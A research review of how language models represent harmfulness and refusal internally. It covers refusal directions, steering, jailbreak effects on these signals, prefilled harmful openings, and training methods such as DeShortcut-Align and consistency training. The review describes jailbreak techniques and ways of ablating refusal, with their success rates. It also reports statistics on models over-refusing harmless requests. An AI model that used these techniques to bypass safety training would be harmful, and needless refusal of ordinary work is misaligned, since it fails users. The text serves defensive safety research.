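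*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one direction in each of 13 open chat models that affects refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work showed that refusal involves several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that models decline, such as those for hate speech, those that need abilities the model lacks, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

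Strong steering along most of these directions still made the model refuse almost every request, harmful or harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, for example, while another produced short expressions of confusion. Removing the direction for one category usually stopped less than a quarter of refusals, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%. The "refusal direction" reported in 2024 therefore seems to be a component that many kinds of refusal share.

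### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the answer

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with markers that a chat system adds to show that the user's turn is over. The model has read the entire request by both points, but they found that models refused harmful requests much less often without the closing markers, which suggested that refusal forms at those markers.

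The researchers sorted requests that contained no jailbreak by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that it refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes, harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused, were closer to.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the answer |
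|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Refused a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

The models' hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those just before the answer grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens. The last token of the request was the only one where, in every model, harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused grouped with other harmless ones.

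They themselves raise the objection that the later states might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then refuse a harmless request because it had come to misjudge the request as harmful, and the clusters would look the same.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first token position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. But steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not evidence that the directions had different effects.

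### The inversion test

Zhao and colleagues needed a question that a model would answer differently if it was recognising harm than if it was refusing. They told the model what a user wanted and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, the normal reply is "No". If steering makes the request seem harmful, the reply should change to "Certainly", a word that models more often use when they agree to help. The table shows the typical replies they report.

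| Request | Without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (steered towards harm) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (steered away from harm) | No |

For the harmless request, steering towards refusal mostly left the reply as "No". This proves little, because a push towards negative words would also leave "No" in place, even if the model's judgement had changed. The result for the harmful request is more informative. The same steering changed "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that the request could cause harm. If the refusal direction had represented harm, adding more of it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

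Steering towards harm made the model refuse a plain request but reply "Certainly" to the question about harm. If steering only made certain words more likely, it could not explain both results. This is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request.

It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. It may promote negative language in general, since "No" is an ordinary answer to the question rather than a refusal to answer it. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, a model steered towards refusal declined to list the benefits of yoga and explained that yoga could be dangerous. The model may have judged the request harmful, or it may have begun to refuse and then produced a reason to match.

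Zhao and colleagues also examined jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion and templates. The refusal signal was generally low, but the harm signal stayed high for some prompts. Further training that made models accept harmful requests left the harm signal largely unchanged.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports a similar result for 12 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some had never been trained to refuse, and others had been edited so that they no longer refused. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of request with an average AUC of 0.982. This suggests that the signal does not depend on refusal, although text classifiers can also score very highly when harmful and harmless examples differ in wording.

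### How three jailbreaks change the two signals

In July 2026, Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three kinds of jailbreak. They computed a direction for each signal from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, and separate directions from the model's states during the first 32 tokens of its answers. The table shows the results for Llama.

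| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Lower than for harmless prompts | High | High |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low | Weaker, but above harmless answers |

Persona framing is the clearest case of recognising harm without refusing. Semantic rewriting, which paraphrases the request, is harder to explain because the model answered the paraphrased prompts even though the refusal signal was high. This result doesn't fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

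It is also strange that the harm signal was lower for these rewritten requests than for ordinary chat, since even a well-disguised harmful request should not look less harmful than chat. The direction came from comparing AdvBench with chat prompts, so it may partly measure how much a request resembles AdvBench's blunt instructions. If so, rewriting would lower the score by changing the style, whether or not the model still recognised the harm.

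In Qwen, the differences between attacks were less clear. Persona framing and semantic rewriting left moderate to high levels of both signals, and only the code disguise made requests look like harmless ones.

The evidence that the harm signal returns during the answer also calls for some caution. Chua and colleagues measured the signal for each kind of prompt at the point in the answer where it peaked, so it would be weaker at a typical point. The harmful and harmless answers they used to compute the direction may also have differed in more than harm. In the paper's examples, the harmful answer opens with "Sure", while the harmless one goes straight to recommending history books. Testing harmless answers that open with "Sure" would show how much of the signal comes from agreeing to help.

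### Training a model to raise both signals together

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful requests would activate both signals. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's internal states and the two directions. For a harmful request, the training minimises

$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m=0.5$, so the loss reaches zero only when both similarities are at least 0.5. For a harmless request it minimises

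$$L_b=\max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero when neither is positive. The same terms apply to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model misses the harm in the request but detects it as it writes. The full method also trains the model on ordinary refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests.

The formula adds the two signals separately, so it doesn't directly make one depend on the other. Any link between them has to develop because the same requests raise both. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions had become more similar in the layers the method targeted.

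Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the attack score fell by about 79% on both models, from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen. The paper calls these scores attack success rates, but its appendix defines them as a judge model's average score from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are not the share of requests that succeeded. On the original scale, Llama's average fell from about 2.7 to 1.4. An answer that discussed the subject without fully serving the harmful aim could score 3, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling.

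The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. The table gives the average attack score over three jailbreaks, followed by the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 / 10.9 | 0.631 / 9.1 |
| Refusals only | 0.180 / 23.9 | 0.312 / 33.9 |
| Refusals, with harmless answers kept close to the original | 0.233 / 6.5 | 0.400 / 9.6 |
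| The same, plus both signals in the request | 0.120 / 3.9 | 0.147 / 5.7 |
| The same, plus both signals in the answer | 0.113 / 7.8 | 0.217 / 10.4 |
| Full method | 0.120 / 3.5 | 0.173 / 2.6 |

Without the two signals, refusal training with the penalty achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in attack score on Llama and half on Qwen. Adding the signals cut the remaining attack score roughly in half and lowered over-refusal further. The models probably became better at separating harmful from harmless requests, because a general increase in caution would have raised over-refusal.

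The results were less favourable on a second test of harmless requests, where over-refusal fell for Qwen but rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%. A version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters went from refusing 2.7% of these requests to refusing 14.8%, although its attack score fell from 0.523 to 0.148.

The code disguise also remained fairly effective. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. Chua and colleagues expected this, because their method strengthens an existing harm signal and these prompts produce a very weak one. They did not test attacks designed to get around the new training.

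### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why a model doesn't stop if a harm signal returns while it is writing. The paper found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

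Starting a model's response with the first words of a refusal is often enough to make even a model without refusal training look safe. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied a refusal opening, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn this pattern just by learning to predict text.

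To measure how deep the effect of refusal training goes, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the trained and base models at each token $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity is zero when the two models make the same predictions. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The trained models' rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening.

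The usual training methods encourage this. People who write example refusals have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it has written itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it has few chances to learn to recover from a harmful opening.

A fixed opening is therefore a shortcut in the model's output, much as a trigger word is in its input. This could explain why persona framing works even though the harm signal stays high. The refusal signal is low when the model chooses its first words, and the model has had little training in acting on a harm signal once its response has begun.

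### Refusing after the answer has begun

Qi and colleagues suggested training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how well this training works when a harmful answer is already well under way. Given the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, a version of Gemma-2 9B trained this way refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The ordinary version refused in at most 1.3% of cases.

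They also found that the harm was still detectable in the middle of an answer. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the internal state there, simple probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy, substantially better than probes at the latest token of the answer.

Inserting the marker often made the model refuse even without a probe. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but over 95% of the time after 500 tokens if the researchers inserted the marker. This test shows only the model's behaviour, because outsiders cannot read the internal states of a commercial model.

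Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm throughout their answers but do not act on it. The marker may instead prompt a new judgement, much as asking the model directly would. In Llama-3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that states at the answer's own tokens became harder to separate as the answer went on, while Chua and colleagues found a strong harm signal in the same model during harmful answers. The two studies used different layers and chose their tokens differently, so it is unclear how much a model recognises harm during ordinary writing.

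Training can also make later parts of a harmful answer less likely. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three open models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. At each token $t$ of an unsafe answer, they measured

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the probabilities that the model gave to that token before and after safety training.

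Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the new method. This means standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before safety training, while the new method made it about 8,000 times less likely. When an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 23.5% of the time on Qwen3 8B with the new method, compared with 60.0% with standard training. On Llama-3 8B, the rates were 29.1% and 41.6%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero.

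Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper safety training, but the total over all tokens also rose about threefold. The method seems to have strengthened the effect by a similar factor throughout the answer, without shifting it towards later tokens. The stronger effect still helps against an attack that gets past the opening of the answer.

### Do the directions track harm or wording?

Simple probes often failed on unfamiliar datasets and on harmless requests with alarming words. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal seems to handle alarming words better. When measured at the end of the request, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless cluster. If alarming words had caused those refusals and the signal had tracked the same words, the requests should have been closer to the harmful cluster. But this was only a general tendency, and the researchers chose the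 requests by how the model responded, not by their wording.

Zhao and colleagues also used the signal as a classifier, called Latent Guard, and tested it on jailbreaks. Of the persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, it correctly classified 75%, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. It also did well on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, so it was not just flagging everything. It may have missed the other quarter of the persuasion prompts partly because harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, as they also found. A direction averaged over examples could miss a kind of harm that those examples did not cover.

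The probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* also worked on datasets they were not trained on. They detected nearly all harmful answers in four test sets and rarely flagged harmless tasks such as mathematics problems. But a long harmful answer contains far more evidence of harm than a short request. A stricter test would use harmless answers on the same dangerous subjects, such as a safety lesson about household chemicals.

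Chua and colleagues' directions are more open to doubt, because AdvBench and ordinary chat differ in sentence pattern as well as harm. Their method reduced refusals of XSTest's harmless questions, which we would not expect if it had only taught the model to refuse alarming words. On Llama, however, much of that reduction came from keeping harmless answers close to the original, before they added the two signals.

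The inversion test gives stronger evidence than a probe because changing the harmfulness signal also changed the model's answers about harm. The test separates recognising harm from refusing, but it doesn't separate recognising harm from reacting to alarming wording, since a model might reply "Certainly" whenever a request seemed alarming. *Which Words a Model Fears* showed that the internal effect of alarming words can cause refusals. Researchers could add that effect to a request for a cake recipe and ask the model whether the request could cause harm. If the model replied "Certainly", alarming wording would be influencing its judgement of harm. If it replied "No" but refused a plain request for the recipe under the same steering, wording would seem to affect refusal separately.

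Researchers could also recompute the harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests that share their wording, then repeat the measurements on persona framing. If the harm signal stayed high, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had recognised the harm and answered anyway. All the direct measurements so far come from open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading commercial models.

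## Training models not to rely on shortcuts

If refusal training leads a model to rely on wording, developers could change the training so that wording no longer predicts the right answer. DeShortcut-Align, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, does this for two surface features, trigger words and the chat format (the markers and standing instructions that a chat system adds around each request). It changes the training examples and the parts of the prompt that the model can use, whereas HARC trains a model's internal signals. DeShortcut-Align made several open reasoning models refuse far fewer harmless requests, but the evidence that the models learned to judge intent is weaker.

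### Why a model might settle on an easy feature

Liu and colleagues explain shortcuts with a simplified model that predicts refusal from two features:

$$\hat{Y}=\theta_C C+\theta_S S.$$

Here $C$ is the user's intent, $S$ is a surface feature, and $\theta_C$ and $\theta_S$ are learned weights. Training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the feature. Suppose both features and the target equal 1 for every harmful request, but training adjusts $\theta_S$ four times as fast because the surface feature is less noisy. When the prediction reaches 1, $\theta_S$ is 0.8 and $\theta_C$ is 0.2. The error is now zero, so the weights stop changing. A harmful request without the surface feature then scores only 0.2.

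Correct answers in mathematics vary so much that no simple feature predicts them all, so a model that relies on one still makes errors and has to keep learning. Refusals are much more alike, and Qi and colleagues found that many even open with the same few words.

The argument makes two strong assumptions, that the surface feature hardly varies and that every target answer is roughly the same refusal. The first fits the chat format, which surrounds every training request, better than it fits trigger words. The second means that the model sees only requests it should refuse, so refusing everything would be a perfect solution, and no amount of extra training on the same data would teach the model to consider intent. Liu and colleagues call their own analysis heuristic.

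*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers another explanation, based on how training on one request affects others. After a training step on request $x$ with answer $y$, the change in the probability of the same answer to another request $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(y\mid x')\propto K(x',x),$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests respond to a change in its parameters. Between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, $K$ stayed high throughout ordinary refusal training, so each refusal example also pushed the model towards refusing the harmless requests. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. This explanation does not need separate stages for the chat format and trigger words, but it also doesn't identify what makes two requests similar to the model.

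Imbalanced training data can create shortcuts in guard models too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two widely used training sets for guards, answers to harmful requests were nearly always labeled "unharmful" if they contained a refusal phrase. Guards trained on such data could change their verdict from harmful to harmless when a harmful answer included a refusal phrase.

### What the training curves show

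Liu and colleagues' training curves suggest that the model relied first on the chat format and then, from about step 40 to step 100, on trigger words, before its updates became very weak. But the curves do not show what the model learned at each stage. A model learning to judge intent might also depend more on the format at first, because it was trained only on prompts in that format and the new behaviour could take time to carry over to other prompts. The later rise in over-refusal could come from a reaction to trigger words, a reaction to sensitive subjects or a general tendency to refuse. The updates were weak because the reward was near its maximum, but this does not show that stronger updates would have taught the model to judge intent.

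A separate test used 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that contained the harmful requests' most influential words. After standard reinforcement learning, the model responded safely to 98.7% of the harmful requests but refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues call this direct evidence of reliance on trigger words. But the same model refused 74% of harmless requests in other tests, so it may have refused almost anything that sounded sensitive. Testing harmless requests on the same subjects without those words would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and Kim's experiment with words such as "shoot" is stronger evidence for trigger words because they changed the training.

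### How DeShortcut-Align works

The method first measures how much each token in a harmful request affects the model's refusal. It replaces the token with a neutral mask and calculates

$$\text{TSS}(x_i)=\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{X}^{(i)},r,y_{<t})-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid X,r,y_{<t})\Big)\right|.$$

Here, $X$ is the full prompt, $\tilde{X}^{(i)}$ is the prompt with token $x_i$ masked, $r$ is the model's written reasoning, and $A$ contains the positions of the tokens in the model's refusal. The researchers average this score over three versions of the prompt: one without the chat format, one with its basic markers, and one that also has standing instructions.

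Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens is −0.9. If masking "kill" lowers the average to −2.4, the word's score is 1.5. Each token of the refusal is typically about 4.5 times as probable with the word as without it, since $e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$. Masking "process" might raise the average to −0.3, because the remaining text could be about killing a snake. The score for "process" would be 0.6, so it would count as influential even though it made refusal less likely.

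The score is also computed with the model's reasoning held fixed. If that reasoning already includes the judgment that the request is dangerous, masking a word in the request may change little, and the score will understate the word's influence.

Next, the method selects the highest-scoring tokens from each harmful request, up to 15 or half of the request's tokens, whichever is fewer. GPT-4o writes a harmless request of similar length that contains all of them, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. From "kill" and "process", for example, GPT-4o might write "What process do gardeners use to kill weeds?" These examples serve a similar purpose to the matched ones in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A human expert judged 98.7% of a sample harmless. The tokens in one published example included "begin", "prices" and fragments of words, so the method does not select only words that sound harmful.

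The last step deals with the chat format. The researchers block the model's attention to the format's tokens and train it to give the same answer without them. For supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X)+\alpha L_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X_{\text{hidden}}),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $X_{\text{hidden}}$ is the prompt with the format hidden, and $\alpha=0.5$. In reinforcement learning, the extra term applies only to answers that a judge model scores above 0.8, so that the model does not learn to repeat poor ones.

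Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests without the format, but gives it no practice answering harmless ones without it. Liu and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for prompts without the format, so it is unclear whether this training makes the model too cautious on them.

### Results on three models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmful requests and 627 harmless ones. For reinforcement learning, they used 400 harmful requests and 220 harmless ones, or slightly fewer for the largest model. To measure safety, they had Llama Guard judge the models' answers to three sets of harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on 300 harmless requests, counting an answer with an unnecessary warning as a refusal.

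Each cell in the table shows two percentages, first for standard training and then for DeShortcut-Align. The rates without the chat format are averages calculated from the published results. The reasoning score is an average across tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Safe with format | Safe without format | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
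| DeepSeek 7B, fine-tuning | 90.2 / 86.1 | 77.4 / 82.5 | 48.7 / 33.7 | 62.1 / 62.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement | 99.9 / 97.1 | 93.4 / 93.4 | 74.3 / 31.0 | 63.9 / 65.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B, fine-tuning | 95.4 / 88.6 | 87.8 / 84.7 | 45.0 / 22.7 | 67.5 / 70.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B, reinforcement | 99.5 / 95.0 | 87.9 / 91.3 | 42.3 / 20.3 | 73.9 / 76.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning | 94.8 / 88.1 | 79.0 / 75.2 | 43.0 / 27.7 | 75.9 / 78.0 |
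| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement | 99.6 / 98.3 | 86.1 / 92.9 | 34.0 / 18.7 | 77.7 / 78.5 |

The reported 72% fall in format dependence comes from the first row, where the gap between the two safety rates shrank from 12.8 to 3.6 points. The 58% fall in over-refusal comes from the second row. The gap shrank in every row, but by only 18% for the fine-tuned Qwen3.

The gap can also shrink because a model becomes less safe with the format, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. In the first row, this drop in safety accounts for about 44% of the change. In the second, it accounts for all of the change, since safety without the format stayed the same. The fine-tuned 14B and Qwen3 models became less safe both with and without the format. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3 produced the clearest gain in robustness, raising safety without the format by almost seven points while safety with it fell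 by just over one.

Qwen3-4B already had a gap of 13.8 points before any of this training, about the same as after standard training. Its dependence on format must therefore have come mostly from earlier training. Unsafe answers also have sources other than the chat format. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had become less safe after learning to imitate another model, and they were less safe with or without the usual format.

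The fall in over-refusal is more convincing because it was at least 31% in every row. In the test with shared words, refusals of harmless requests fell from 94.7% to 32.7%, while safe responses to harmful ones fell only from 98.7% to 98.0%. If safe responses count as refusals, $d'$ rose from about 0.6 to 2.5, so the model had become much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. But GPT-4o wrote the harmless requests in both the training data and this test, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

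Other safety methods had different trade-offs on the 7B model. STAR-1, a fine-tuning method, had nearly the same over-refusal as the fine-tuned DeShortcut-Align model (35.0% against 33.7%). It was safer in the normal format (90.7% against 86.1%) but less safe without it (75.3% against 82.5%). RealSafe-R1, also a fine-tuning method, was safer than either but refused 69.0% of harmless requests. TARS, which uses reinforcement learning, refused only 12.3% of harmless requests, but its safety rate was 79.0%. Adding DeShortcut-Align to PPO, another reinforcement learning method, reduced over-refusal from 79.3% to 34.7% and the format gap from 17.4 to 5.7 points.

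Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds only on the small Qwen3-1.7B. On average, the gap fell from 23.8 to 11.9 points and over-refusal fell from 34.1% to 27.9%, while safety in the normal format hardly changed. No other group seems to have published a test of the method yet.

### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with only one part of the method at a time. The table again gives percentages.

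| Training | Safe with format | Safe without format | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 |
| With harmless examples only | 85.9 | 71.5 | 28.0 |
| With hidden format only | 91.1 | 86.2 | 48.0 |
| With both | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| With harmless examples only | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 |
| With hidden format only | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
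| With both | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 |

The harmless examples account for all of the fall in over-refusal, and hiding the format accounts for the gain in robustness. In reinforcement learning, the harmless examples alone nearly doubled the format gap, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. This fits the idea that a model relies more on one shortcut when training removes another. With the full method, dependence on format also rose at first, then fell after the researchers switched on the consistency term.

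Including harmless examples mattered more than choosing the words by their influence. With randomly chosen words, fine-tuning reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, about two thirds of the reduction with high-scoring words. The random version was less safe, however, at 80.2% compared with 85.9%.

### Attacks that the training did not target

Liu and colleagues tested the 7B models on 100 AdvBench requests with three automated attacks. One added optimised suffixes to the requests, and the other two had a language model repeatedly rewrite them. DeShortcut-Align raised the average share of attacks that failed from 82.7% to 91.7% after fine-tuning, and from 92.7% to 97.7% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain after reinforcement learning came from the suffix attack, which failed 95% of the time, up from 84%.

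They conclude that the model judges harmful intent and has not just switched to other shortcuts. But the standard reinforcement-learning model resisted the two rewriting attacks 96% and 98% of the time, and it also refused nearly all the harmless requests in the test with shared words. A model can therefore resist attacks well while judging intent poorly. The researchers would have needed to test harmless requests rewritten in the same way to tell whether a model was judging intent. The attacks may also have been somewhat familiar, since the reinforcement-learning data came partly from a collection of jailbreaks used online.

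### Consistency training against jailbreaks

Hiding the chat format is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to requests that a model refused when plain but answered with a jailbreak. One method trained the model to give its own original refusal to the jailbreak version. Another made the model's internal states match across the two prompts, by minimising

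$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{jailbreak}})-h_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{plain}})\rVert^2$$

over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the attack success rate in one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The rate averaged 5.7% over two tests, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on internal states left the attack success rate at 38.1%, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues did not include harmless requests in the training, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

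Training on a fixed set of refusals may lead a model to memorise the training prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write new answers to the jailbreak version $\tilde{x}$ throughout training. For each token, they compared its probability with the one from a frozen copy that received the plain request $x$:

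$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

They then trained a separate attacker against each model. It succeeded on 97% of new harmful requests before this defence, about 5% after training on fixed answers, and almost none after the new method. (The abstract implies 13% for fixed answers, which does not match the detailed results.)

Context can make a request harmless, so a model that learns to ignore context can misjudge requests. For example, it might treat a novelist's question about how a burglar feels while opening a lock as a question about burglary, and refuse it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this by training on harmless requests framed like jailbreaks. The model writes four answers to each request, and the researchers train it on one that is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refuses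 roughly 9% of the requests all four times. The researchers drop these requests, although they are the ones on which the model most needs correction.

Evidence from another problem suggests that consistency training often teaches a model to ignore a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four such methods in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using two small models that answered multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The hint always came before the question in training. When hints of similar strength were compared, one method removed 82% of the errors caused by hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of those caused by hints placed after them.

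Varying the hint's position during training helped the model handle hints in later positions, but it still did not distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the approach to more kinds of failure, including persona attacks. Gupta and colleagues note that one of the paper's models, trained to cope with frustrated users, resisted a persona attack better when the persona's details came before the question but worse when they came after.

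### Intent or a longer list of patterns?

Earlier research gives reasons to doubt that contrastive examples teach language models the intended rule. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that models could switch to another shortcut when counterexamples to the first made up about 1% or less of the training data. Harmless examples made up more than a third of the data for DeShortcut-Align, but the model still became more dependent on format when trained without the consistency term.

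Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that slightly edited pairs teach a model the features that people changed, but can stop it from learning other useful features. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that such pairs had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary new data.

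The harmless examples in DeShortcut-Align could create a new shortcut. The instructions given to GPT-4o suggest settings such as education, fiction and computer security, so a model might learn that an academic or fictional setting makes a request acceptable. After fine-tuning with DeShortcut-Align, safety fell by 9 to 14 points on WildJailbreak, a set of automatically written jailbreaks, and by less on the other two test sets. Such a shortcut would produce this result if WildJailbreak's prompts use similar settings, but a general reduction in caution could also produce it.

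*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence on kinds of attack left out of its training. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when its training also included optimised suffixes and jailbreaks written by people. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. A defence can therefore work on new kinds of attack, but these attacks may leave the original request intact inside a longer prompt, in which case a model could still rely on the request's alarming words.

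A more decisive experiment would train a model on changes of vocabulary and format, then test it on the past tense, verse and requests that only imply their aim. It would apply each change to both harmful and harmless requests. The possible lessons of the training predict different results:

| What the model learned | Harmful requests with unseen changes | Harmless requests with the same changes |
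|---|---|---|
| To judge intent | Refuses more | Answers at least as often |
| To ignore context or refuse more generally | Refuses more | Refuses more |
| A longer list of patterns | Little change | Little change |
| That certain settings are acceptable | Refuses less in those settings | Answers more in those settings |

People who had not seen the original requests would need to confirm that the altered harmful ones still conveyed their aim. The researchers should also train a second model on the same number of harmless requests, without matching their wording to the harmful ones, to show how much the matching adds. If the model trained on matched requests separated harmful from harmless requests better across all the unseen changes, it would most likely be responding to intent. If the improvement shrank as the changes became less like the training examples, the model would probably have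 learned a broader set of patterns.

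## Reasoning about rules and checking answers

With matched examples and consistency training, a model still has to infer from examples which requests to refuse. Developers can instead teach it written safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. They can also check the answer for harm, which helps when a request does not reveal its purpose. Both approaches should make safety depend less on wording, but a model's reasoning can still lead to a harmful answer, and the guard models that check answers can also learn shortcuts.

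### Training a model to reason from written rules

OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment" in December 2024, in a paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, and used it to train its o1 models. To create the training data, a model receives a request $x$ together with the relevant safety policy $s$, then writes out its reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$. A judge model that can also see the policy discards poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to minimise

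$$-\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x).$$

The reasoning in these examples refers to a policy that the model is no longer given, so the model has to learn what the policy contains. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge model scores each answer. The judge is given the policy but not the reasoning, to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks good.

This training should make shortcuts less useful. Liu and colleagues argued that refusals are so alike that one easy feature can predict them all, but the reasoning behind a refusal differs from request to request. When asked how to kill a Python process, the model would have to write that a process is a running program and that no rule forbids stopping one, and it could not predict that text from the word "kill" alone.

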